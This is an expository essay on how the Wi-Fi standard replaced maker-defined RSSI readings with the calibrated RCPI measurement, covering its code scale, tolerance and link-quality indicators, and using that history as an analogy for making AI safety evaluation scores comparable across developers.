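# From RSSI to RCPI: what a Wi-Fi measurement standard shows about making AI safety scores comparable

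## What makes two measurements comparable

A Wi-Fi device reports the strength of the radio signal it receives as a number called the received signal strength indicator (RSSI). The Wi-Fi standard, IEEE 802.11, originally let each manufacturer choose the scale for that number. In 2008, the IEEE 802.11k amendment added a second measurement, the received channel power indicator (RCPI), with a fixed unit and a limit on its error. The safety and capability scores that AI developers publish resemble RSSI in that each developer can choose its own test questions and grading method, so two developers' percentages may not measure the same thing.

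### One signal, two numbers

Suppose the same signal reaches two Wi-Fi cards. A Cisco card, with a scale from 0 to 100, reports 48. A card with an Atheros chip, with a scale from 0 to 127, reports 35. The readings still disagree when converted to percentages of full scale, at 48% and 28%. Even if both cards report 40, the Atheros card is receiving about 32 times as much power as the Cisco card.

Only the makers' own conversions can turn these readings into a power. For Atheros, you subtract 95 from the reading. Cisco provides a lookup table with an entry for every reading. The table is irregular, with the same power listed for readings of 55 and 56, and a single power for all readings from 94 to 100, so nobody could work out the power from the number 48 alone. The conversions show that both cards received −60 dBm.

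A decibel (dB) expresses the ratio of two powers on a logarithmic scale. The unit dBm fixes the second power at one milliwatt (mW), so that the result is an actual power and not only a ratio. Cisco gives the formula in a 2008 guide for network engineers:

power in dBm = 10 × log₁₀(power in mW ÷ 1 mW)

The logarithm of 50 is about 1.7, so a 50 mW transmitter has a power of 17 dBm. Converting the −60 dBm signal back to milliwatts means dividing −60 by 10 and raising 10 to the result, which gives 10⁻⁶ mW, a millionth of a milliwatt. The minus sign means only that the power is below one milliwatt. An increase of 10 dB multiplies the power by ten, and an increase of 3 dB roughly doubles it. The two readings of 40 above convert to −70 dBm (Cisco) and −55 dBm (Atheros), and this 15 dB difference gives the factor of 32.

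Buchman and Lung, in *On the relationship between received signal strength and received signal strength index*, ran into the problem while trying to locate devices indoors by matching their signal readings against a map. From one spot, they scanned the same access point with a Microchip radio, which gave 148, and shortly afterwards with an Intel card, which gave −49. Intel's cards report power in dBm. Buchman and Lung could find no published conversion from Microchip's RSSI values to dBm, so they compared the two devices over several access points and fitted a straight line: power = 1.17 × RSSI − 216.

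The fitted line converts the reading of 148 to about −43 dBm, which is 6 dB, or a factor of four in power, above what the Intel card showed. A gap of that size is not surprising, because a single scan is a weak test of a line fitted to averages and the Microchip radio's readings moved in jumps worth about 7 dB. But the two readings still disagree, even though they now share a unit. The Intel card was also the reference for the fit, so any error in its readings passed into the formula.

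The conversions that Buchman and Lung collected give the following readings for one −60 dBm signal.

| Maker | Reading | Route from the reading to dBm |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | −60 | None needed |
| Atheros | 35 | Subtract 95 |
| Cisco | 48 | Lookup table, one entry per reading |
| Symbol | 21 to 26 | Lookup table with six levels, 10 dB apart |
| Microchip | 130 or 136 | Fitted formula; readings move in steps of six |

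All of these makers were complying with the standard. Frontline's *Device Scanner RSSI Values*, a help page for a Wi-Fi analyser, reproduces its wording. The standard fixes the part of a transmission during which the device measures RSSI. For one type of radio it also requires RSSI to rise with received power, and for another it explicitly leaves absolute accuracy unspecified. Under the standard, RSSI is intended for relative use. For example, a laptop choosing the stronger of two access points compares two readings from its own radio, so it doesn't need a unit.

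### How an AI safety score comes about

A developer starts with a prompt set, the inputs that the model will receive in the test. Some are plain requests for harmful help and others are disguised. For its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI takes some of the harder prompts from real usage and some from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. The developer runs each prompt through the model and passes the responses to a scorer. The scorer consists of a judge (a person or another AI model), a rubric that tells the judge what counts as harmful, and a threshold above which a response counts as unsafe. The unsafe rate is the share of responses that count as unsafe.

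OpenAI says it tests for disallowed content with a standard prompt set and a harder "challenge" set, and that an automatic grader checks the outputs. One of its main metrics, "not_unsafe", is the share of responses with no unsafe output, or one minus the unsafe rate.

Small choices in scoring can change the result a lot. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 of a model's responses for harm from 1 to 5. Sixty get a 3 or higher, and 25 of those get a 4 or higher. The same responses then give an unsafe rate of 6% if the threshold for unsafe is 3 and 2.5% if it is 4.

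OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to talk a model into giving forbidden hacking help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These scores can be compared because both models went through the same company's test, much as a laptop can compare two access points through one radio. If a competitor reported 95% on its own prompts, nobody could tell from the scores which company's model refuses more. A refusal rate also differs from an unsafe rate, since a model can answer a suspicious request without revealing anything harmful.

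Developers publish many of these results in a system card, the document that reports a model's evaluations at release. Cards are long. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's card for two models, reports that the card runs to more than 200 pages. Cards also mix scores with judgements. In the same card, Anthropic reports cybersecurity test results and raises its assessment of one catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low". Cards also change after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on September 3, and its change log records revisions to the alignment section six days later.

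### The vocabulary of measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, has terms for the ways two results can fail to match. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), run by eight international organisations, defines them in the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM). The definitions below follow the third edition. An ISO/IEC draft of the fourth edition went out to a vote in April 2026.

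An unsafe rate qualifies as a measurement under JCGM's VIM3 because entry 2.1, *measurement*, includes counting, but a single verdict of "unsafe" does not, since it is a label and has no size. The draft fourth edition adds a chapter on properties without size, which anyone drafting rules for scorers may want to consult.

The measurand is the quantity a measurement is meant to determine, together with the conditions that define it. JCGM's VIM3 entry 2.3, *measurand*, gives the example of a steel rod. If the measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C, a measurement at 23 °C needs a correction because the rod's length changes with temperature.

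RSSI causes this kind of confusion. In a 2011 message to a Linux developers' mailing list, Eduard GV quotes another developer's explanation that Atheros chips cannot measure absolute power and instead report how far the signal is above the background noise as RSSI. If so, subtracting 95 from the RSSI gives the signal's power in dBm only while the noise is at −95 dBm. If other equipment nearby raises the noise by 6 dB, which Eduard GV considers realistic in a crowded band, a −60 dBm signal reads 29 and converts to −66 dBm. In AI testing, "unsafe rate" can likewise mean the share of unsafe replies to single requests or the share of long conversations in which the model gives an unsafe reply at some point, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

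A reference point is the agreed place in a system where the quantity is measured. Cisco's guide gives the example of a radio bridge that puts out 20 dBm. The antenna cable loses 3.35 dB and the dish antenna adds 21 dB in the direction it faces, so the effective radiated power is 37.65 dBm. Both power figures are correct, but they differ by a factor of 58, so a reader can't use either one without knowing which side of the antenna it refers to.

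Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 refused some questions and passed them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, so testers had to decide how to score those questions. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers, which gave a blended score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. A blended score describes what a customer receives, while a score that counts refusals as failures describes what Fable 5 does by itself.

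Resolution is the smallest step that a reported value can take. (JCGM's VIM3, entry 4.14, instead defines *resolution* as the smallest change in the quantity that produces a visible change in the reading.) The Microchip radio's resolution was about 7 dB. An unsafe rate from 200 responses has a resolution of half a percentage point, because each unsafe response adds that much to the rate. Printing the rate with two decimals therefore adds no information.

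A reading can have fine resolution and still be inaccurate. ECC's *Measurement uncertainty assessment for field measurements* (2017), a recommendation from Europe's radio regulators, gives the example of a weighing scale that displays steps of 100 g and is wrong by 2 kg. Tolerance here means the largest difference a standard allows between the reported value and the true or reference value, though JCGM calls this the "maximum permissible error" and advises against using "tolerance" for it. One of ECC's worked examples includes an attenuator, a part that weakens a signal by a set amount, with a manufacturer's tolerance of 0.8 dB. The AI equivalent would be a rule that a laboratory's unsafe rate for a given model and prompt set must fall within, say, 2 percentage points of a reference value, which somebody would first have to establish.

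Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same laboratory measures again with the same setup. Under JCGM's VIM3 entry 2.20, *repeatability condition of measurement*, the repeats should also fall within a short time. Buchman and Lung scanned once a minute and discarded access points whose readings fluctuated, keeping only the repeatable ones. AI scores also vary between runs because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. The same 1,000 prompts might yield 60 unsafe responses today and 52 tomorrow. Repeatable results can still have large errors. A card can read 6 dB too high every time, and a judge can overlook the same kind of harmful answer in every run.

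Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories measure the same thing. The Intel and Microchip readings, 6 dB apart after conversion, are a small test of it with two instruments. For an AI score, a second laboratory would test the same model with its own staff and computers, and perhaps its own judge. JCGM also allows the procedures to differ, and asks that a specification list which conditions changed and which stayed the same. Without that list, nobody can trace a disagreement between two laboratories to the judge, the prompts or the model's settings.

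### Four meanings of "standardised"

People call a measurement standardised when it has a shared unit, a shared procedure, a bounded error or an enforced bound, but a measurement can have one of these without the others.

A shared unit means that everyone reports on the same scale with the same zero, as Intel's −49 dBm and any other maker's dBm figure do. In metrology, a shared unit isn't enough to make two results comparable. JCGM's VIM3 entry 2.46, *metrological comparability of measurement results*, requires that both be traceable to the same reference. Entry 2.41, *metrological traceability*, describes this as an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations, each of which adds some uncertainty. The Microchip formula's chain has only one link, and its reference is a laptop. Nearly everyone already reports AI scores as percentages, but they are percentages of different things.

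A shared procedure can be a basis for comparison, since JCGM accepts a procedure as the reference at the end of the traceability chain. RSSI had part of one, because it fixed when to measure, but it had no common unit. Two AI laboratories that used the same prompts, judge, rubric and threshold would share most of a procedure, but they could still set up the model differently. Even if their scores agreed, that would not show that the judge was right.

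A bounded error is a stated limit on how far a result may be off. ECC recommends something similar for field checks on radio transmitters. It says that every measurement should come with an assessment of its uncertainty, the range in which the true value probably lies, and that each measuring method should specify the largest uncertainty allowed. ECC also warns that an uncertainty calculation for one setup applies to another only if the components and procedure are identical. An error figure for one prompt set and one judge is therefore of little use for estimating the error in a score from a different prompt set or judge.

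An enforced bound is a limit that somebody checks, with consequences for those who fail to meet it. Salsbury's *Test Uncertainty* uses "conformity assessment" as the most general term for showing whether instruments stay within their specified limits of error. Sometimes the limit is legally binding. *Repeatability*, a provision in UK regulations of 2006, requires successive results under the same conditions to differ by little compared with the maximum permissible error. For AI scores, an inspector could give a laboratory a model with a known reference result and withhold recognition if the laboratory's score differed from that result by more than the tolerance.

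## How Wi-Fi engineers defined RCPI

Work on a better signal measurement began well before the 2008 amendment. In October 2002, an IEEE requirements draft for radio measurement listed the groups that might run Wi-Fi equipment, from private individuals and shops to internet providers and governments, and considered which measurements each would need. Task Group k, the committee that wrote 802.11k, took up RCPI in 2003. In May of that year, Joseph Kwak, an engineer at the wireless technology company InterDigital, gave the IEEE group proposed wording. InterDigital had first applied for a patent on the measurement two months earlier, so it had a financial interest in Kwak's wording.

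### The complaint about RSSI

In *SYSTEM AND METHOD FOR RECEIVED CHANNEL POWER INDICATOR (RCPI) MEASUREMENT*, a European patent filed in 2004, Kwak and Dick (2011) complain that RSSI has "no unit definitions and no performance requirements". Nobody could test whether a device measured RSSI accurately, because there was no definition of what counted as accurate. Even within one device, the scale differed between the older DSSS type of Wi-Fi radio and the newer OFDM type. Kwak and Dick conclude that network managers could not use RSSI to decide when to move a laptop to another access point or how to spread devices across several.

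They also object that RSSI adds together the wanted signal, the noise and any interference, so in a crowded area the reading can be high while the link is poor. RCPI adds together the same three things, so it doesn't solve this problem, and the patent includes a second measurement to deal with it.

### Readings in dBm that still disagreed

Independent tests later supported the main complaint. In *Differences in RSSI readings between different Wi-Fi devices*, Lui and Li (2011) compared 17 models, including USB adapters, laptops and phones, at the University of New South Wales. They put each device on a trolley, at the same height as the access point and in a fixed orientation, and recorded readings for four or five minutes at each of 15 distances between 0.3 and 35 metres. They did this in a hallway and on an outdoor path during the university vacation, when fewer people walked past.

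At 1 metre in the hallway, the mean readings ranged from −24.5 to −67 dBm, a factor of nearly 18,000 in power. Both extremes came from Netgear cards that Lui and Li judged not to report sensible values. Without those two cards, the range is about −30 to −49 dBm, still a factor of about 80.

| Device | Mean reading at 1 m, indoors (dBm) | Fitted change per tenfold distance, outdoors (dB) |
|---|---|---|
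| Netgear MA101 | −24.5 | −3.8 |
| Intel 2200BG | −30.4 | −9.3 |
| Netgear WG111U (2.4 GHz) | −38.0 | −20.7 |
| Netgear WG111v2, card A | −49.0 | −5.1 |
| Netgear WPN111 | −67.0 | −2.6 |

All of these readings were already labeled dBm, but no standard limited their error. Each card's driver, the software that connects it to the operating system, had converted the chip's internal settings to dBm by a method the maker chose.

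The last column of the table shows a worse problem, which is that the devices' readings fell at different rates as distance grew. In open space, received power falls by about 20 dB each time the distance grows tenfold. Lui and Li fitted a straight line to each device's outdoor readings against the logarithm of distance. The slopes ranged from −2.6 to −20.7 dB per tenfold increase in distance, so some cards' readings barely changed while others fell by about the full 20 dB.

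Adding a constant cannot correct a wrong slope. On the fitted lines, the WG111U reads −34.9 dBm at 1 metre and the WG111v2 reads −48.5 dBm. Adding 13.6 dB to every WG111v2 reading makes the two agree there. But at 10 metres, the WG111U reads −55.7 dBm and the corrected WG111v2 reads −40.0 dBm, so the correction has widened the gap at that distance from 2 dB to 15.7 dB. A better correction would also stretch the WG111v2's scale by a factor of about four, but that would multiply its random fluctuations by the same factor.

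A correction for each model might not be enough either. Three cards of the same Billion model gave slopes of −17.9, −14.1 and −18.6 dB. Some of that spread may come from the surroundings, since Lui and Li saw unexpected deviations even with a careful set-up. The peer-reviewed version, *Differences in RSSI readings made by different Wi-Fi chipsets* (Lui, Gallagher and colleagues, 2011), also reports that several samples of the same device did not perform identically.

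The tests covered complete devices, so they can't show how much of each disagreement came from the antenna and how much from the chip or driver. Lui and Li asked manufacturers how their cards combine the signals from several antennas, and none replied. A standard meant to produce comparable readings has to settle such questions in its definition of the measurement.

### What RCPI measures

RCPI is a measure of the received power of a frame, the unit in which Wi-Fi devices send data. Much of its definition was in place by July 2005, when *Normative Text Changes for LB73 RCPI Comments* (Kwak, 2005) proposed changes in response to 108 of the 120 ballot comments about RCPI.

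RCPI measures the total power in the selected channel, including signal, noise and interference. A receiver can measure this total without working out how much of it comes from the wanted signal. But different mixtures can give the same total. If a signal of −60 dBm arrives with interference of −60 dBm, the power doubles to −57 dBm, the same reading a clean signal of −57 dBm would give.

Because the total includes noise, the definition must also specify a bandwidth. A receiver that measures a wider band of frequencies collects more noise, and doubling the width adds 3 dB to the noise. Kwak and Dick assumed a fixed width of 22 MHz. In the July 2005 draft, Kwak replaced it with 1.1 times the channel's width, which gives 22 MHz for a 20 MHz channel and also works for channels of other widths.

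The reference point is the antenna connector, where the signal passes from the antenna to the receiver. *LB78 Normative Text Changes for Comments Assigned to Joe Kwak* (Kwak, 2006) defined it as a logical point, so a device doesn't need a physical socket there. The power there includes the antenna's gain. If a device has several antennas, the connector is a "virtual point representing the aggregate output of the multiple antennas".

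This choice limits what RCPI can make comparable. Suppose two laptops sit side by side, and one laptop's antenna picks up 4 dB more power from the direction of the access point. Its receiver gets more power, so its RCPI reading should be 4 dB higher than the other's, even if both are correct. RCPI measures the signal as a particular device receives it, so someone mapping signal strength in a building would still need to correct for the antennas.

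The word "aggregate" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the sum or the average of the antennas' powers. With two antennas receiving equal power, the sum is 3 dB above the average, and with four it is 6 dB above. In *Resolution for comments received for CC on D0.1 for subclause 38.3.25*, Fang (2025) proposed removing this ambiguity in 802.11bn, a newer version of Wi-Fi, by specifying the average over all active receive chains.

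Engineers have found it harder to settle which part of the frame to measure. Kwak and Dick had the device measure the entire frame, including the preamble (a known pattern at the start), as did Kwak's 2005 draft. Hart (2019) found in *Resolutions to CIDs 2559 and 2560* that the rule had come to depend on the type of radio. The oldest types measured the frame, most later ones measured only the part that carries data, and those using millimetre waves measured the preamble. In a comment to the IEEE (2022), a reader pointed out that three types of radio had no RCPI definition. *RSSI and RCPI related changes*, Brian's 2026 message to the group that maintains the standard, still proposed to reconcile passages that placed the measurement in different parts of the frame.

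Where in the frame a device measures can affect the result, because some parts are stronger than others. In one 802.11bn frame format, the training fields, which help the receiver adjust to the signal, have 3 dB more power than the data. Under Fang's text, the device measures a training field and subtracts 3 dB before reporting RCPI. Without that instruction, two careful engineers could measure the same frame, one in the training field and one in the data, and get power readings that differ by a factor of two.

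### From power to a code

A device sends RCPI as an eight-bit code, a whole number from 0 to 255. For a received power P in dBm, between −110 and 0, the code is:

RCPI = 2 × (P + 110)

For a signal of −60 dBm, P + 110 is 50, and the code is 100. To convert back, you halve the code and subtract 110. The Cisco and Atheros cards that reported 48 and 35 for a −60 dBm signal would both report 100 on this scale if they measured without error, and nobody would need a manufacturer's conversion table.

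| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Below −110 dBm |
| 1 | −109.5 dBm |
| 100 | −60 dBm |
| 220 | Above 0 dBm |
| 221 to 254 | Reserved |
| 255 | Measurement not available |

Each step is worth 0.5 dB, so the 221 codes from 0 to 220 cover a range of 110 dB. The lowest and highest codes are open-ended, so a 0 means only that the power is below the scale. A reader who converts that 0 to exactly −110 dBm will overestimate the power.

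Kwak's 2005 drafts contain a small contradiction about rounding. The text describes rounding to the nearest 0.5 dB, but the formula beside it keeps only the whole-number part of the result. For a power of −59.6 dBm, the calculation gives 100.8, which becomes 101 if rounded to the nearest step and 100 if the fraction is dropped. Hart's 2019 document uses a formula that always rounds down. Half a decibel makes little difference to a Wi-Fi link, but a programmer following Kwak's text and another following his formula could get different codes from the same measurement.

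The patent had reserved every code above 220. By July 2005, Kwak had defined 255 as "Measurement not available". A laptop searching for a network can request a report of how strongly an access point received its request, and the access point must send 255 if it has no measurement. If it sent 0, the laptop would interpret the missing measurement as an extremely weak signal. Codes 221 to 254 remain free, so a later version of the standard can define them without changing the existing codes.

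RCPI also has its own labelled field in the messages that devices exchange, so a recipient can recognise it without knowing the sender's settings. Kwak and Dick had suggested that devices could put RCPI in any field meant for RSSI, with a separate setting to show which quantity the field held.

In the July 2005 draft, an access point can ask a device to report when the signal from another access point crosses a limit. Because RCPI has a defined scale, its limit can be absolute, such as a code of 80, which means −70 dBm on any device. For RSSI, the limit can only be relative to the device's own RSSI reading for the access point it is using. The draft therefore kept RSSI alongside RCPI, still for relative comparisons.

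### What a tolerance of 5 dB permits

A device's RCPI may differ from the true power by up to 5 dB in either direction. For a −60 dBm signal, one conforming device can report −65 dBm (code 90) and another can report −55 dBm (code 110). These reports are 10 dB apart, which is 20 steps on the scale and a factor of ten in power.

The steps are therefore much finer than the accuracy, but they are still useful for comparing readings from the same device. A laptop can detect its signal falling from code 100 to code 96, a drop of 2 dB, even if both readings are 5 dB too high. But if two laptops report 100 and 96, either one could be receiving more power.

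The same uncertainty affects absolute limits. If an access point requests a report when the power falls below −70 dBm, a device that reads 5 dB too low will send one once the true power drops below −65 dBm, while a device that reads 5 dB too high won't send one until the true power drops below −75 dBm.

Kwak and Dick note that 5 dB matched the accuracy already specified for an earlier Wi-Fi power measurement. In 2005, however, an IEEE white paper on 802.11p, a planned version of Wi-Fi, concluded that the accuracy and timing specified for RSSI and RCPI were insufficient for several of 802.11p's intended applications.

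In July of that year, the draft required each measurement to be within 5 dB. In a presentation for the 802.11p group at that month's meeting, Dick Roy raised the question of a confidence level. In September, *Normative Text Changes for RCPI Accuracy Change* (Kwak, 2005) revised the requirement to "+/- 5dB (95% confidence interval)". The new wording is more realistic, since no manufacturer can promise that every reading will be within a limit, but it is also looser. About one reading in 20 can now be off by more than 5 dB, so two conforming devices can now differ by more than 10 dB. Fang's 2025 text for 802.11bn uses the same 5 dB and 95% figures.

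The usual difference between two devices' readings depends on the kind of error. Suppose their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If 95% of errors are within 5 dB, the standard deviation is 5 ÷ 1.96, or about 2.6 dB. The standard deviation of the difference between the devices is √2 times as large, about 3.6 dB, and 95% of the differences are within about 7 dB. But if one device always reads 5 dB high and the other 5 dB low, they will differ by 10 dB on every frame, and taking more measurements won't reduce the difference.

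Neither Kwak's 2005 wording nor Fang's specifies what the 95% is a share of. It could be repeated measurements on one device, measurements across different signal strengths, or all of a factory's devices. A manufacturer whose devices are accurate except for one bad unit in 20 might pass if the 95% refers to devices and fail if it refers to repeated measurements on one device. A laboratory testing the requirement would have to choose an interpretation before deciding how many devices and frames to measure.

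The tolerance also applies to only part of the scale. In the patent, it covered the whole scale, from −110 to 0 dBm. From July 2005, the drafts applied it only "within the specified dynamic range of the receiver", the span of signal strengths that the receiver can handle. Fang's text requires 802.11bn receivers to handle signals from −82 dBm, for the slowest ordinary transmissions in a 20 MHz channel, up to −30 dBm in the 5 and 6 GHz bands. If these limits mark the dynamic range, the tolerance covers 52 dB of a 110 dB scale. A device can still report a code outside that span, but the tolerance doesn't limit its error.

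The tolerance is wide, but because it holds at every signal strength, it limits the kind of fault that Lui and Li found. Between 0.5 and 35 metres outdoors, the WG111U's mean reading fell by 34 dB and the WG111v2's by 8 dB, a difference of nearly 26 dB. If a device is within 5 dB at both distances, its measurement of the change between them can be off by at most 10 dB, so two such devices can differ by at most 20 dB. At least one of these two would therefore have missed the tolerance if the signal fell by the same amount for both. Antenna gain cannot explain the difference, because a constant gain shifts the readings at both distances equally.

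### Input power and link quality

Kwak and Dick's second measurement, the perceived signal to noise indicator (PSNI), was meant to show how well a link works. They regarded the frame error rate, the share of frames that arrive damaged, as the ideal measure. But a device needs several hundred to several thousand frames to measure this rate accurately, and two rates are comparable only for frames of the same size sent at the same speed. Measuring the ratio of signal to noise at the antenna would be faster, but Kwak and Dick rejected it for comparing quality between devices because demodulators, the circuits that turn radio signals back into data, vary widely in how many frames they recover from the same input.

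PSNI instead uses signals inside the demodulator that are available for every frame, such as how far each received symbol is from where it should be. Each manufacturer can choose which signals to use, as long as PSNI has the required relation to frame errors. For example, a receiver that loses 10% of its frames must report a PSNI of 32 at 1 Mbit/s with 125-byte frames, and 213 at 54 Mbit/s with 1,250-byte frames. The patent lists 14 such points, and the reported value may be off by up to 8 steps (1 dB) at each.

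Between these points, a formula sets the scale:

PSNI = 8 × (E − 4.4 + D − C)

Here E is the energy received per bit relative to the noise, in dB, as observed in the demodulator. D adjusts for the data rate and how the radio encodes the data. C corrects for error-correcting circuits that perform worse than they should in theory. For a 5.5 Mbit/s link without error correction, the patent gives E as 9.6 dB and D as 7.4 dB, and C is zero. The sum in the brackets is 12.6 dB, and multiplying by 8 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101, the PSNI that the patent lists for 10% frame errors at that speed.

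An engineer could check a device against these points without knowing how it calculates PSNI, by adding noise to a signal until the device lost 10% of its frames and then reading the PSNI it reported. However, the patent specifies the relation only for white Gaussian noise, which is steady and spread evenly over all frequencies. Kwak and Dick argue that PSNI should also predict errors under other conditions, but they report no measurements to support this.

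By January 2006, the drafts contained a simpler ratio, the received signal to noise indicator (RSNI). Kwak's draft combines RCPI with the average noise plus interference power that the device measures while the channel is idle, which the draft calls ANPI:

RSNI = (RCPI − ANPI) ÷ ANPI

Both powers must be in milliwatts for the subtraction. If RCPI is −87 dBm and ANPI is −90 dBm, the total power is twice the noise power, so the signal is as strong as the noise and the ratio is 1, or 0 dB. Subtracting the dBm figures directly would wrongly give 3 dB.

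Calculating RSNI doesn't require a table of frame errors. A constant calibration error also tends to cancel out of the ratio, because the same receiver measures both powers. By September 2006, the IEEE definition specified that both powers are measured on the channel and at the antenna connector. Kwak and Dick had considered this input ratio inadequate for comparing quality between devices, because it leaves out the demodulator's effect.

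A commenter raised another weakness of RSNI during a 2007 IEEE ballot. The device measures the signal while a frame is arriving but averages the noise over periods when no frame is expected. The committee accepted the point in principle and replied that it had defined ANPI to permit many implementations.

This difference in timing can make interference look like a better signal. Suppose a signal arrives at −80 dBm and the idle noise is −95 dBm, so RSNI is 15 dB. Another transmitter then interferes at −80 dBm, but only while the frame is arriving. RCPI rises by 3 dB because the total power has doubled, but the idle noise measurement does not include the interference. RSNI therefore rises to 18 dB, even though the true ratio of signal to noise plus interference has fallen to about 0 dB.

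The draft that Task Group k sent for approval in February 2008 had received 105 votes in favour, 5 against and 5 abstentions (Kerry and Paine, 2008, *11k D12.0 to REVCOM*). One unresolved objection was that the draft set no limit on how often a device could ask others for measurements. IEEE published the standard on June 12, according to its *TASK GROUP k* page.

Input power alone can be a poor guide to the data rate a user gets. Two laptops could both report an RCPI of 106, or −57 dBm, even though one can use a much higher data rate. Suppose the first receives a signal free of interference, with noise at −95 dBm, a ratio of 38 dB. The second receives a −60 dBm signal and equally strong interference, a ratio of 0 dB. Under the patent's formulas, a receiver with no internal losses has a PSNI of 8 × (ratio + 9). The first laptop is above the top of the PSNI scale and could use the full 54 Mbit/s.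 The second has a PSNI of 72, enough for 6 Mbit/s but below the 83 it needs for 9 Mbit/s.

In return, input power is easier to define and check. An engineer can feed a known power into the connector and compare it with the RCPI code the device reports, whatever the demodulator does afterwards. People defining AI safety scores face a similar choice. A second laboratory can repeat a refusal test on fixed prompts much more easily than it can measure the harm people do with a model, but the refusal rate indicates that harm only indirectly.

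A quality measure also needs more upkeep than a power measure. PSNI depends on a table with separate entries for different speeds and encodings, which engineers would have to extend whenever Wi-Fi added a new speed or encoding. Fang's 2025 text alone covers four new combinations of encoding and error correction. The 2005 RCPI code needs no change to describe the power of signals that use them.

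## What happened after RCPI was standardised

RCPI has not replaced RSSI in the IEEE's own documents, although some descriptions of Wi-Fi say it mostly has. In 2019, eleven years after the amendment, the standard still had radios supply RSSI for every frame and RCPI only under a condition. The drafts of Wi-Fi 8, the next generation, still use RSSI. RCPI became part of the reports that devices send each other about the network, but for years it was not defined for some widely used types of radio.

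### RSSI and RCPI side by side

When a frame arrives, the radio passes a list of values to the MAC, the part of a device that organises frames and decides when to send them. Hart's 2019 document includes this list for the oldest type of radio. It has separate entries for RSSI and RCPI, each ranging from 0 to 255. A note restricts RCPI to devices with radio measurement (the functions introduced by 802.11k) switched on, a condition that doesn't apply to RSSI.

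On most radios, RCPI also arrived later than RSSI. These radios measured RCPI over the data, which comes after the preamble, so they had no value yet when they notified the MAC that a frame had started. Hart points out that the RCPI entry in this first notice could only be 255, the code for "measurement not available". The actual value followed in a second notice at the end of the frame. Software that had to act on a frame's strength before the frame ended could therefore use only RSSI. Millimetre-wave radios were an exception, because they measured RCPI in the preamble.

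IEEE approved Wi-Fi 5 in 2013, but it was among the types that still had no RCPI definition of their own when a reader complained in 2022. Kim (2022), in *LB258 Misc CIDs*, responded by proposing definitions for Wi-Fi 5, Wi-Fi 6 and three less common types. The committee evidently accepted at least the Wi-Fi 5 definition, since Brian's 2026 message describes that part of the standard in Kim's terms. The same message proposes a definition for Wi-Fi 7, which still lacked one.

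Kim also changed the existing definitions. Measuring power in the preamble is more practical for receivers, so Kim moved the measurement there for most types. Kim also dropped the rule that a device must assume a bandwidth 1.1 times the channel's width, because for a 160 MHz channel this means 176 MHz, and the extra 16 MHz lies in neighbouring channels. Removing the factor lowers the noise by only 0.4 dB, less than one step of the RCPI code, but a device that actually measured over the wider band could also have picked up transmissions from neighbouring channels.

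In the same round of comments, a reader objected to the statement that RSSI is for relative use, arguing that it is useless to know that one signal is stronger than another without knowing by how much. The reader asked the committee to delete the passage or explain how anyone should use a number without a unit. Kim recommended rejecting both requests. RSSI had been unitless since the beginning of 802.11, and Kim saw no need to change that while the committee was extending RCPI to more radios. Device makers could decide how to use RSSI.

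Work on Wi-Fi 8, the trade name for 802.11bn, still uses RSSI. In IEEE 802.11's *38.3.23 UHR receive procedure*, a draft from 2025, the radio passes two RSSI values to the MAC at the start of a frame. In *AP Transmission Power Signaling*, Kneckt, Monajemi and colleagues (2025) respond to a commenter on the roaming rules who asked that a device obtain at least an access point's RSSI or signal-to-noise ratio before moving to it.

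### Signal units in Linux

The signal strength that a computer displays depends on what information the operating system has about the number from the Wi-Fi driver. In about May 2008, shortly before IEEE published 802.11k, the Linux developer Randolf tried to make drivers state their units. In *mac80211*, Randolf complained that the existing code used confusing names and barely defined the units of signal and noise. The patch added flags for a driver to declare whether its signal values are in dBm, in dB relative to an unspecified reference point, or in unspecified units. If the values are not in dBm, the driver must also give the highest value it can report, so that a program can at least calculate a percentage of full scale.

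Randolf went through the drivers and listed what each could provide. Of the 17 entries, 11 are in dBm, one is in dB and five are unspecified. Randolf chose the more cautious option when in doubt, and put a question mark beside the unit for five of the six entries not in dBm. Even a developer with the source code could not always tell what a card was reporting.

| Driver | Signal unit | Highest value | Basis of the "quality" figure |
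|---|---|---|---|
| ath5k | dBm | Not needed | RSSI |
| iwl-4965 | dBm | Not needed | Signal-to-noise ratio and other inputs |
| rt2x00 | dBm | Not needed | RSSI and success in sending and receiving frames |
| p54 | Unspecified | 127 | No figure |
| rtl8180 | Unspecified (uncertain) | 65 | Unclear |
| zd1211 | dB (uncertain) | 100 | Not stated |

The last column covers link quality, a second number that several drivers reported as a percentage. One driver based it on RSSI alone, while others added different inputs. A reading of 70% could therefore mean different things on two cards, even if both reported signal in dBm.

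Randolf wrote that the flags also allowed for "possible new units like RCPI in the future". By July 2010, *enum_ieee80211_hw_flags*, a page of the kernel manual (Berg, 2010), listed flags for dBm and for unspecified units but none for RCPI. The flag for dB with an unspecified reference point was no longer listed. Berg asks developers to avoid unspecified units if they can and recommends dBm "since it is standardized between different devices".

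This is true of the unit but not of the accuracy. Lui and Li's tests in New South Wales had found large disagreements between cards that all reported in dBm. The flag can't reveal such errors because it records only what the driver's developer believes the unit to be. Randolf's table lists ath5k, a driver for Atheros chips, under dBm, although Eduard GV's message expressed doubt that these chips can measure absolute power.

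Linux also did not need an RCPI flag because RCPI encodes a dBm value. A driver can convert even an inaccurate dBm reading to an RCPI code, so a device can send a correctly formatted RCPI without meeting the tolerance.

### Beacon reports, roaming and mesh networks

RCPI is mainly useful in messages between devices, where the recipient has no information about the sender's hardware. An access point can request a beacon report from a laptop, which lists the access points the laptop can detect, with an RCPI for each. A frame report gives the average RCPI of the frames received from a particular sender and the RCPI of the latest frame.

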